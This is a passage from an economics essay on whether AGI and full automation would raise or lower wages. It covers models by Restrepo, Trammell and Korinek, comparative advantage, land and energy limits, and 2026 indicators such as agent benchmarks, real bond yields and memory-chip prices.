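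The average wage never falls below its starting level of 0.50, which illustrates Restrepo's result that AGI does not lower workers' total pay, although some workers, like the bookkeepers, may lose pay. To prove this, he imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before and earn the old wage. If the new wage were lower than the old one, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

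This result does not contradict the fall from 3.09 to 1.14 in the robot example, because the two economies start differently. Restrepo's begins with no compute, and his model has no other capital, so people lose no capital by moving to the zone. In Trammell's model, each person starts with 100 units of equipment that somebody else may own. If workers moved to a zone without robots, they would have to rent equipment at 11.4 percent instead of 1.5. Keeping 100 units each would cost 11.4 a year, more than twice the 4.6 they would produce. Their best option would be to rent 5 units each, produce 1.71, pay 0.57 in rent and keep 1.14, the same as they earn outside.

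Restrepo's theorem therefore guarantees people what they could earn without anyone else's capital, which for most workers today is much less than their wage. He concedes that the theorem also fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise a similar objection in the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell argues that a powerful AI might use up the resources people need to start producing on their own. He put the chance that the average real wage will be higher a hundred years after AGI than today at 70 percent before reading the paper and 71 percent afterward.

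The labor share shrinks toward zero because pay has a ceiling while compute keeps growing. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and the world's computers at about 10²¹, an estimate from early 2023. If a brain does 10¹⁶, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. Labor could still receive half of all income until computers caught up. That would take about 44 years at the pace of 1980–2007, when capacity grew a thousandfold, or 16 years if capacity doubled every year. Labor could therefore keep a large share of income for decades, even if AGI arrived soon.

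### The path to the ceiling

How wages change before that point depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, machines take over work gradually and total pay rises. If algorithms are the obstacle, machines take over each kind of work as soon as they can do it, and pay can jump up or down. When machines take over the last task that a group of workers can do, that group's wage must drop, because it had included a premium for work nobody else could supply.

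Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees such a premium in the pay of construction workers on American data centers. They earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32 percent more than workers on other building sites. But the higher pay may come from an ordinary building boom, in which case it would end with the boom whether or not machines became able to do the work.

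AI could also raise wages by doing research. When Restrepo adds science to his model, better technology raises the output of people and machines in the same proportion. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and technology improves a third as fast because ideas become harder to find, output grows by 40 percent a year and wages by 10 percent, while the labor share keeps shrinking. When Korinek and Suh let AI do research, wages grow ever faster after their initial collapse. But in Trammell's model of capital working alone, research that improves only workerless factories lowers the wage. Faster research therefore helps workers only if it makes their work more productive.

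### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists expect people to keep well-paid work even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This principle, which goes back to Ricardo, is that everyone gains by specializing in the work for which they give up the least. The economist and blogger Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that an hour of computing used for one task is no longer available for another, so machines should do the work where their advantage is greatest and people should do the rest.

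Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or pack 1,000 parcels in an hour, while a person can translate 1 page or pack 50 parcels. The machine is faster at both, but for each parcel it packs, it gives up translating a tenth of a page, while the person gives up only a fiftieth. If machines are needed for some of the packing, a parcel sells for as much as a tenth of a translated page, and the person earns the equivalent of 5 pages an hour by packing instead of 1 by translating.

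Critics often reply that computing keeps getting cheaper. One answer, given in an exchange under the essay on Noahpinion, Smith's blog, was that using fewer physical resources does not lower the opportunity cost, meaning the value of what the machine could do instead. In the example, if the machine becomes ten times faster at both jobs, it still gives up a tenth of a page for each parcel, and the person still earns 5 pages. Trammell responds similarly to the worry that a robot could do someone's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Under constant returns, that kilowatt-hour can produce a lot of other things, so it becomes expensive.

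The person loses if the machine improves only at packing. If it can pack 10,000 parcels an hour, each parcel is worth a hundredth of a page, and 50 of them earn half a page. The person goes back to translating and earns 1 page. Comparative advantage guarantees only this page, because it ensures that people who trade are no worse off than if they had made everything themselves. Restrepo's zone without AGI rests on the same guarantee, which does not protect a wage that depends on other people's capital. In the cheap-robot economy, people and robots both have work and everyone is better off trading than working alone, but the wage is 63 percent lower than before.

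Kevin Drum, quoted in Angry Bear's *Will AI take all the jobs?* (2024), objected that people would hardly all keep working just to free the last 0.01 percent of computing power for a better use. But in Restrepo's model, computing power does not run out of good uses, because each unit adds as much to output as the one before. The more serious objection is that owners can build more machines whenever an hour of machine time earns more than it costs. Computing is scarce only to the extent that machines are expensive to build, which is why the cost of a robot determines the wage in Trammell's model.

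Machines can do every kind of work even if people have a comparative advantage in some. In Restrepo's model, a growing economy soon needs more bottleneck work than people can supply, so machines do it too. People then compete with machines, and the cost of doing the work by machine determines what people are paid for it, much as a small country takes its prices from a large trading partner.

In a repost two years later, Smith stressed that he had called plentiful, well-paid jobs possible, not certain. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* describes a world where people keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of current wages. The principle of comparative advantage does not rule this out.

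### Work that only people can do

Hanson also considered the possibility that buyers might still prefer a person even if machines could do every task. If people always spend 5 percent of national income on services that only humans can provide, wages rise with the economy instead of falling with computer prices. With his parameter values, the wage doubles about every 28 months, whereas without such services it halves every two years.

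The same assumption would eventually bring wages back up in the cheap-robot economy. At the initial income of 12.5 per person, spending five percent on human services would be too little to raise the wage. Once income reached 23, that spending would be enough to employ everyone at 1.14, and the wage would then rise with income. Counted in machine-made goods, the wage would pass its old level of 3.09 when income reached 62, which would require about five times the original capital. If owners saved half of what they earned, this would take about 30 years.

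Restrepo denies that such work would let wages rise forever, because he thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. If some finite amount of compute makes patients indifferent between the AI and a person, a human therapist's wage cannot exceed the price of that compute. The ceiling might be high. In the example with bookkeepers and carers, where a unit of compute earns 0.25, a therapist whose hour takes 1,000 units to match could earn up to 250. But he expects much of this work to pay less than the ceiling, because it stays with people only when they do it cheaply enough.

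Whether wages have a ceiling thus depends more on whether some amount of machine service can fully replace a human service than on the share of income people spend on human services. If machine and human services are imperfect substitutes, as in Trammell's formula (√K + √L)², the wage keeps rising even as the labor share falls.

Some roles are reserved for humans by definition or law. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which a family pays five silver pieces to a member of the priestly line for a firstborn son. Fradkin replied that a virtual priest was easy to imagine. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic," and expect them to come under growing pressure. If AI judges proved fairer and more consistent than human ones, leaving decisions to people might become hard to defend. A robot priest could make deliberate mistakes to pass as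 human.

*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discusses the "relational sector" as something that may stay scarce. There is little evidence yet on how much people would pay for its services when machines offer a close copy. Today's spending on teachers, nurses and waiters is a poor guide, because buyers have not had that alternative.

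The preference would also have to be strong among people with money to spend. When the labor share is close to zero, most spending comes from the owners of capital, so wages depend on how much those owners want human company and service. For a similar reason, Ricardo thought workers should want the rich to keep servants. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep some horses for pleasure, but that no economic law guarantees that there will be enough such jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay above any particular level.

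## Land, energy and materials as the limit, 2024–2026

In Trammell's cheap-robot economy, the wage stays at 1.14 however many robots owners build, because they also build the equipment each robot needs. But if every worker, human or robot, also needs land or energy in fixed supply, each new robot leaves less for the others and the wage keeps falling. Full automation should then be expected to lower wages unless technology improves fast enough to offset the crowding.

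In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says land was the bottleneck of production for most of history. The Industrial Revolution made labor the bottleneck instead, and AI may reverse this by making labor something factories can produce.

### More workers on the same land

Korinek and Suh separate inputs that investment can multiply, such as computers, robots, power plants and factories, from those it cannot, such as land, minerals and sunlight. In an extension of their model, the owners of a fixed factor always receive the same share of income. If that share is 10 percent, and machines and people do the same work, the wage is

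w = 0.9 × A × (K + L)^(−0.1) × M^0.1,

where A is productivity, K the number of machines, L the number of people and M the amount of the fixed factor. A hundredfold rise in machines plus people multiplies the wage by 100^(−0.1), or 0.63, which is a fall of 37 percent. Productivity would have to rise by 58 percent to offset it.

The next table sets productivity at 1 and gives each person one unit of land.

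| Machines per person | Output per person | Wage | Landowners' income per person | Machine owners' income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 99 | 63 | 0.57 | 6.3 | 56 |
| 9,999 | 3,981 | 0.36 | 398 | 3,583 |

The wage falls slowly, by 37 percent for each hundredfold increase, while the landowners' income grows as fast as output.

The figure of 58 percent is for a fixed number of machines, but higher productivity makes machines more profitable, so owners build more of them. In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine that does one person's work costs one unit of output. With their values, owners keep building until a machine earns 14 percent of its price a year, enough to cover 10 percent for wear and a 4 percent return. A person earns the same as a machine, so the wage ends at 0.14, compared with a floor of 0.5 when there is no fixed factor. If productivity then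 doubled, each machine would earn 28 percent, and owners would build until they had 1,024 times as many machines, each earning 14 percent again. The wage would also return to 0.14.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion for steady technical progress. Even if it improves people and machines equally, the wage eventually stagnates at a level that depends on the return savers demand. Faster growth can raise that level by raising the return.

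A fixed factor can also end labor's scarcity before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain for people and wages rise forever. When they add a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years an extra person adds no more to output than an extra machine. With the fixed factor, each new machine earns less than the last, so owners eventually stop adding machines. Automation continues, and people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks without more machines to work alongside them.

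The dates are less reliable than the pattern because they depend on how scarce the resource is at the start. If M is 1, the resource limits output only a little at first, and labor would stay scarce for centuries under the values used in the other simulations. Owners would keep investing until there were more than 100,000 machines per person.

### Returns to scale and substitution

Trammell's essay on wages sorts the possible outcomes by how well machines replace people and by what happens to output when the quantities of machines and people both double. His table shows which way wages move as machines become very plentiful after full automation, if the technology for people's own work stays the same.

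| Doubling machines and people | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles output | Rises or falls | Falls |
| Doubles output | Rises | Rises or falls |
| More than doubles output | Rises | Rises |

Only one of the six combinations, decreasing returns with perfect substitution, reliably lowers the wage. Suppose output is the square root of K + L, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of people. With one person, raising the number of machines from 1 to 99 lowers the wage from 0.35 to 0.05. If output is instead the square of K + L, perhaps because a larger economy allows more specialization, the same increase raises the wage from 4 to 200. Trammell thinks that people who expect cheap robots to ruin wages usually assume decreasing returns without noticing.

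Trammell and Korinek give a condition that settles the ambiguous case in the top row when technology improves only machines. In effect, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1 divided by the fixed factor's share of income, so with a share of 10 percent, the elasticity must be below 10. For example, take the formula (√K + √L)², which has an elasticity of 2, and raise it to the power 0.9 to allow for land. With L fixed at 1, increasing K from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 1.6 to 6.1. The fixed factor therefore lowers wages in the long run only if machines are very close substitutes for people, or if its share of income becomes much larger.

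### Wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guessed that the chance of wages falling below what people need to stay alive is about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125.

In the short run, Barnett expects the shortage to be of ordinary equipment and infrastructure. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take extensive planning and years of permits. The number of AGI workers could therefore grow faster than the roads and factories they need. But AGI could also speed up construction and research, so he finds it plausible that wages will rise for many years after it arrives.

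He argues that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As long as there is still much to invent, more AGIs produce more inventions, which can outweigh the crowding. Once inventions run out, land and energy limit production again, as land did before the Industrial Revolution.

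In past farming economies, and in Samuelson's model, wages could not stay below subsistence because the population shrank when they fell that low. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor. The lowest possible wage would then be the cost of the energy an AGI uses to do the same work. He expects this to be less than a person needs to live on, because people tire and lose concentration.

Growth over 30,000 years is weak evidence about wages in 2125. The formula also makes the fall in wages look slow when land's share is 10 percent, since even with 9,999 machines per person the wage is only 60 percent lower than with none. But people need food, and growing it takes land. Suppose that feeding one person takes a tenth of a unit of land. In the table, renting that land costs 0.01 when there are no machines, about 1 percent of the wage. With 99 machines per person, it costs 0.63, more than the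 wage of 0.57.

Measured in land, the wage has fallen by 99 percent. Higher productivity throughout the economy would not help, because it raises wages and rents by the same percentage. To help workers, new technology would have to grow food on much less land or let computers run where crops do not grow. Barnett's conclusion depends less on whether invention stops than on whether food and housing keep competing with machines for the same resources.

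Barnett's odds account for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AGIs govern or manage. He is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could live on investments, government support and charity, but he does not rule out them losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

### The small share of resource owners

The main reply is that natural resources earn only a small share of income today. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put that share at less than 5 percent worldwide. It has shown no trend for half a century, although the population doubled. At 5 percent, a hundredfold rise in machines plus people would lower the wage by 21 percent instead of 37 percent. Trammell also considers constant returns a reasonable approximation, as long as the economy is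 not too far from today's.

Full automation could greatly increase the share of income that goes to owners of land, energy and materials. The share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between these resources and everything else is 1. If the elasticity is lower, the share rises toward 100 percent as machines multiply. The next table compares two economies in which resource owners start with 5 percent of income.

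| Machines plus people | Wage, elasticity 1 | Resource share, elasticity 1 | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Resource share, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 5% | 0.45 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 5% | 0.03 | 84% |

With the lower elasticity, a hundredfold increase cuts the wage by 97 percent. Eden and Kuruc's flat share is evidence against a rapid rise of this kind, but it cannot show that the elasticity is 1, because the share would also stay flat if resources were hard to replace and technology kept reducing the amount needed. Their measure covers fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not city land. They limit their conclusions to population sizes close to those of the past.

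Energy is still plentiful. Trammell and Korinek point out that people use it at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, closing that gap would take more than four centuries. But they also calculate that, with a resource share of 5 percent and productivity growth of 1 percent a year, full automation would raise output growth from 1.5 percent a year to 20 percent. If energy use also grew by 20 percent a year, the gap would close in about half a century.

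*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models the approach to such a limit, including the need to get rid of waste heat, and finds that demand must eventually exceed what the Earth can supply. But it takes the growth of demand as given. In a real economy, scarce energy would become expensive and people would use less of it.

Technology can also weaken the link between output and energy. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) projects AI's electricity use to the middle of the century. Demand grows much more slowly than the use of AI if computing keeps becoming more efficient, but rising incomes push it up if the efficiency gains slow or stop. In Korinek and Suh's formula, using the resource a hundred times more efficiently would cancel the effect of a hundred times as many workers, human and machine.

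Machines that do research could raise wages further. Eden and Kuruc find that extra people raise income per person in the long run, because their ideas are worth more than the resources they use. An AGI that invents things would bring the same benefit. In one estimate cited by Trammell and Korinek, productivity eventually rises with about the cube root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many researchers would multiply productivity by 4.6, far more than the 1.58 needed to keep the wage from falling. The return on machines would rise as owners built more of them, and the wage would rise with it. This is the optimistic period in Barnett's account, and it could last a long time. However, the estimate comes from human researchers and a much smaller range of researcher numbers.

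### Wages and rents together

Restrepo expects AGI to limit any fall in wages by helping to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if AGI does not do this, wages and income from resources together must still rise. The reasoning is the same as for his zone without AGI, except that people take their land with them. If they can still produce what they did before, they will trade with the AGI economy only if they gain by it.

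In the example with 99 machines per person, wages plus rents rise from 1.00 to 6.88 per person, not counting income from machines. Someone who owns an average amount of land receives almost seven times as much as before, but someone who owns none loses 37 percent of their pay and can no longer afford food. A tax of about 15 percent on rents would pay for everything each worker used to buy, including food.

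Without such a tax, a person's gain or loss depends on how much land they own. Someone with a tenth of the average holding would collect just enough rent to pay for the land that grows their food, and their wage would buy 37 percent fewer machine-made goods than before. People in the poorest half own about a tenth of the average wealth today, though their share of land may differ.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) looks at the same problem from the buyer's side. When AI makes software, design and manufactured goods cheap, people can spend what they save on things that remain scarce, such as homes in good locations. This spending drives up prices, and the owners receive the gains. A worker whose wage buys more manufactured goods each year may therefore be able to afford less housing.

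### Shortages that investment can end

Korinek and Suh expect microchips, and the equipment and factories that make them, to be bottlenecks in the short term. Companies can build more of these, so they are not fixed factors, but Korinek and Suh do count the rare minerals that go into chips as fixed. Trammell and Korinek are less worried about minerals, because rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. More energy would make it possible to extract them, so the limit is energy.

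A shortage of buildings and equipment can lower wages more, while it lasts, than a fixed supply of land does. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI workers multiply while buildings and ordinary equipment stay the same. If that ordinary capital earns a third of income, a hundredfold rise in human and AI workers together cuts the wage by 78 percent, about twice the fall that land causes in Korinek and Suh's formula. The wage returns to its original level once ordinary capital has also grown a hundredfold. It cannot recover this way when land is the limit, because nobody can build more land.

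So far, the limits on AI itself have been temporary. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI systems produced about 125 tokens, the pieces of words that language models generate, per person per day in 2024. The available energy could have supported 44,500, so installed hardware was the limit that year. At 2024 prices, the electricity that American AI companies are projected to use in 2028 would cost about $23 billion, a small part of their expected revenue.

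Energy could become the next bottleneck as companies install more hardware, though this bottleneck would also be partly temporary. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, and their owners can charge more until others have built enough. The sites, minerals and sunlight they depend on would hold wages down permanently only if technology could not raise the output from these resources as fast as the number of machines grew.

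## What would tell the conditions apart, and the indicators in 2026

Scarce capital, full automation and a fixed factor can each lower wages, but they have different effects on the return on capital and on the income of people who own natural resources.

| | Scarce capital | Full automation | Fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | Rises, then falls back as owners invest | Rises and stays high | Falls as machines multiply |
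| Wage | Dips, then recovers | Follows the cost of a machine that can replace a worker | Falls along with the return on capital |
| Resource owners' share of income | Roughly steady | Roughly steady | Grows |
| Effect of further investment on the wage | Raises it | None | Lowers it |

A shortage of land or energy lowers wages in the long run only if machines are close substitutes for people, so the predictions for a fixed factor assume that they are.

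Scarce capital and full automation look the same at first. The return on capital jumps in both Simon's economy and Trammell's cheap-robot economy. It later falls back only in Simon's. In Korinek and Suh's model, the slump in wages can last 21 years if people save 30 percent of their income, so it could take two decades to tell from the return alone which condition held. A more direct indicator is how much human work machines can do, and at what cost.

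### What AI agents can do, and at what cost

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, systems that carry out a job on their own, on work that clients have paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, software and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare an agent's result on each project with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

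The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. Eight months later, in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Better models may not explain the whole increase, because Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer ones ran with stronger supporting software.

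The share of projects that agents could not do well enough fell from 97.5 to 83.9 percent, a pace of about 20 percent a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages eventually fall to the floor if automation proceeds faster than 18 percent a year. The comparison is rough, because the index covers only work that freelancers can deliver over the internet, and firms have not necessarily handed over the jobs that agents can do. But if the whole economy automated at that pace, investment could not keep up with automation.

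The index also helps estimate how cheap agents must be to be worth trying. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost $144,000, or $600 each and about $24 an hour. Suppose a client lets an agent try first and hires a person if it fails. With a success rate of 16.1 percent, the client saves $600 about one time in six, so an attempt is worth making if it costs less than about $97. When the success rate was 2.5 percent, the limit was $15. These limits include the client's own time, so spending two hours checking a drawing, at $24 an hour, uses up half of the $97. Under full automation the agent would succeed nearly every time, and no client would pay a freelancer much more than the cost of an attempt.

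AI has improved faster at work that a computer can check than at work that requires judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ranks tasks by how long they take people. On its original chart, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

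Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI ran a similar check, giving tasks from its own work to six models, including the two in the title, which lead its capabilities index. None met the standard it expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculates that the forecast task lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's, when the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time.

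These results are evidence against full automation of office work in 2026, though they are weak evidence of how long the gap will last. Agents that did open-ended work as reliably as employees, and at lower cost, would be strong evidence for full automation.

None of these tests covers physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid advances in robotics out of their scenarios and, largely for that reason, do not look beyond 2030. The indicator to watch is a robot's cost per hour of useful work. A robot that costs $100,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $5 an hour before interest, power and repairs. If such robots could do most building, warehouse and care work, pay in those jobs would fall toward that figure. The premium paid to builders of American data centers is only weak evidence that people are still scarce in physical work.

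### Whether institutions set the pace

AI's capabilities could also advance much faster than its use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society, more than progress in its capabilities will. They note that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

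*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies. In the newer essay, they and Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and do not treat the obstacles as permanent. They want institutions to change so that people benefit sooner, for example by making drug testing faster.

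Slow adoption would give investment time to catch up, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. So if Kapoor and his co-authors are right, a sudden collapse in wages is unlikely. But if machines can eventually do everything, a slower pace does not change where wages end up, unless law or custom reserves some work for people. Institutions can also delay the recovery in wages, because permit requirements can slow power lines and railroads as well as AI.

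The strongest evidence for their view would be a long delay between when agents can do a job cheaply and when firms let them do it. The data from OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence than they seem, because these companies know their own models best and have strong reasons to use them. Short tasks there probably reflect the models' limits on messy work more than resistance from institutions. Kapoor and his co-authors report similar limits. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by agents.

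New companies could shorten the delay, because a firm that starts with AI has no old organization to change. They would not help where the obstacle is a law, because laws bind new and old firms alike. Adoption speed in lightly regulated industries, such as software and marketing, is therefore a better test of the organizational delay than adoption speed in medicine or legal services.

### Real interest rates and borrowing by AI companies

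If automation makes capital scarce, firms compete for savings and push up the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Investors can observe the real rate in the yield on government bonds whose payments rise with prices. For ten-year US Treasury bonds, this yield rose from 2.04 percent in May 2026 to 2.64 percent in September (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*) and was 2.91 percent on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

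The rise began earlier. The average real yield on Treasury bonds with more than ten years to maturity rose from −0.31 percent in 2021 to 2.45 percent in 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*). *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year rates between February and September 2026 was in real rates, so fear of inflation was not the main cause.

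The timing is consistent with a shortage of capital. Korinek and colleagues expect the supply of capital to adjust slowly between now and 2030, so its owners would receive some of AI's productivity gains as a higher return. AI companies are also borrowing much more. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 through mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The companies have also been spending their own cash, so the bonds understate their AI investment.

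Governments are borrowing even more. The bonds issued by mid-August amount to an annual rate of about $350 billion, while Robertson puts the US budget deficit at $1.9 trillion. In October the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of finance experts whether worsening government finances had contributed substantially to higher long-term yields. About 80 percent agreed, with responses weighted by confidence, though many added that other causes mattered (Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026)). Robertson's sources also mention strong growth, expected increases in central bank rates, and the end of central banks' bond purchases.

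The economist Robin Brooks thinks AI has little to do with the rise in yields. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) looks at which parts of the American economy save more than they invest. In the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers, while the government was borrowing heavily. But the data end before the rise in yields from May onward, and companies that remain net savers can still push up interest rates if their net saving falls.

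Brooks used a second test in early November, when worries about tighter rules for data centers sent AI stocks down. He argued in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that yields should have fallen if AI investment had been pushing them up, but they hardly moved. Yet three weeks earlier, during another slide in AI stocks, the ten-year Treasury yield had dropped from more than 5.3 percent to 5.1 percent. Neither episode settles whether AI investment was raising yields, because investors often buy government bonds when stocks fall, whatever the reason, and a bad week for stocks may not change companies' plans to build.

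Government borrowing is probably the larger cause of the rise in real rates, so the rise is weak evidence that automation has made capital scarce. Higher rates can still lower wages. Suppose firms had to earn 0.9 percentage points more on all their capital, as much as the real Treasury yield rose between May and December. Moll and colleagues assume that using a machine for a year costs 11.5 percent of its price. Starting from that figure, the cost would rise by about 8 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, the long-run wage would be about 5 percent lower than otherwise. Someone who saw wages lag could then blame automation for a loss caused by government borrowing.

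The return that companies earn on their investments would help show whether automation or government borrowing is raising Treasury yields. Automation should raise that return along with yields, while government borrowing should make companies cancel their least profitable projects. But corporate returns and Treasury yields can diverge for decades, as they did before 2020.

High rates could also prolong the shortage they reflect. The investment analyst Matt King, whom Robertson quotes, expects real yields to rise until they stop the borrowing that is pushing them up. Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger thinks they begin to affect growth at 3 to 4 percent, only slightly above the December level.

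### Memory chips and the price of machines

The clearest shortage of capital in 2026 is in memory chips, which data centers, phones and personal computers all need. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity (reported in Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). Global smartphone shipments fell by 22 percent in the third quarter, the largest drop on record (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

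IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and by another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682, which implies an increase of about half from roughly $455 in 2025. Some of the increase comes from a drop in sales of cheap phones. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The direct loss to workers would be small. Someone who earns $50,000 and buys an average-priced phone every three years would pay about $76 more a year, or 0.15 percent of their pay.

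The shortage matters more as a sign of whether capital can catch up. High prices give chipmakers a reason to build factories, and IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. Relief would take longer if AI companies' demand kept growing faster than the factories' output, and some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. Even a fall in demand might not end it soon. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI cools off. If memory prices fall back after the new factories open, that will be consistent with scarce capital as the cause. If they stay high for many years despite heavy investment, the limit may be something that factories cannot supply, such as a mineral. Market power is another possible cause, because a few companies make most of the world's memory chips and could gain by expanding slowly.

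A chip shortage that raises prices hurts workers if they need computers to do their jobs, because it lowers their marginal product. If AI can already do their jobs, the shortage protects them, because an employer will pay a person up to what the machine costs.

Memory is also only a small part of the investment goods that Caselli and Manning assumed would not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Testing the assumption requires a price index for all machines and buildings, divided by one for consumer goods. If computing equipment makes up a tenth of investment and its price doubles while other prices stay the same, investment goods as a whole cost 10 percent more. If a rise that large lasted after the new factories had opened, it would undermine their guarantee that better technology raises the average wage, but if it ended by 2029, it would only have delayed the gains. Import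 tariffs and shipping costs can also change the ratio, so the test works best if the machines that become more expensive are the ones bought mainly by AI companies.

### Electricity, land and minerals

Higher electricity prices alone do not show that energy has become a fixed factor. A war can raise the price of fuel, as the conflict with Iran could in 2026, and utilities can raise prices to pay for old grids.

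Comparing the price of electricity with the cost of supplying it from a new plant would help tell a temporary shortage from a lasting one. Suppose a new plant can supply electricity for 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, including a normal profit, while data centers pay 10 cents. The extra 4 cents go to owners of existing plants and disappear as others build. If construction instead drives the cost of supply from a new plant up to 9 cents because good sites and fuel become expensive, most of the increase is rent on resources, and more building will not remove it.

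The broadest indicator is the share of income that goes to owners of natural resources. Eden and Kuruc's estimate of less than 5 percent mostly describes the years before the AI boom, so it is a baseline for judging later changes. The estimate excludes city rents, which could rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as limits on building homes.

If resources were hard to replace, their share of income would rise early. Suppose the share starts at 5 percent and the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is 0.5. Doubling the combined number of machines and people then raises the share to 9.5 percent and lowers the wage by 9 percent. An oil shock could raise the share as quickly, but would not keep it rising for decades. If the elasticity is 1, the same doubling leaves the share at 5 percent and still lowers the wage by 3 percent. A sustained rise would therefore be strong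 evidence that resources limit wages, but a flat share would rule out only the severe case in which resources are hard to replace.

Faster research could hide the effect by raising productivity at the same time. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. For workers who compete with machines for land and energy, the speed of research on crops, housing and power matters more. If AI sped up that research too, rents could stay low even as the number of machines grew.

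## Wages since 2023 and forecasts to 2030

Real wages in the United States rose in 2024 and 2025, the second and third full years after ChatGPT's release, and stalled in 2026. The next table covers American businesses. Its changes in consumer prices and the labor share are calculated from other figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Change (%) | 2024 | 2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
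|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly compensation | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Consumer prices | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Real hourly compensation | 2.4 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
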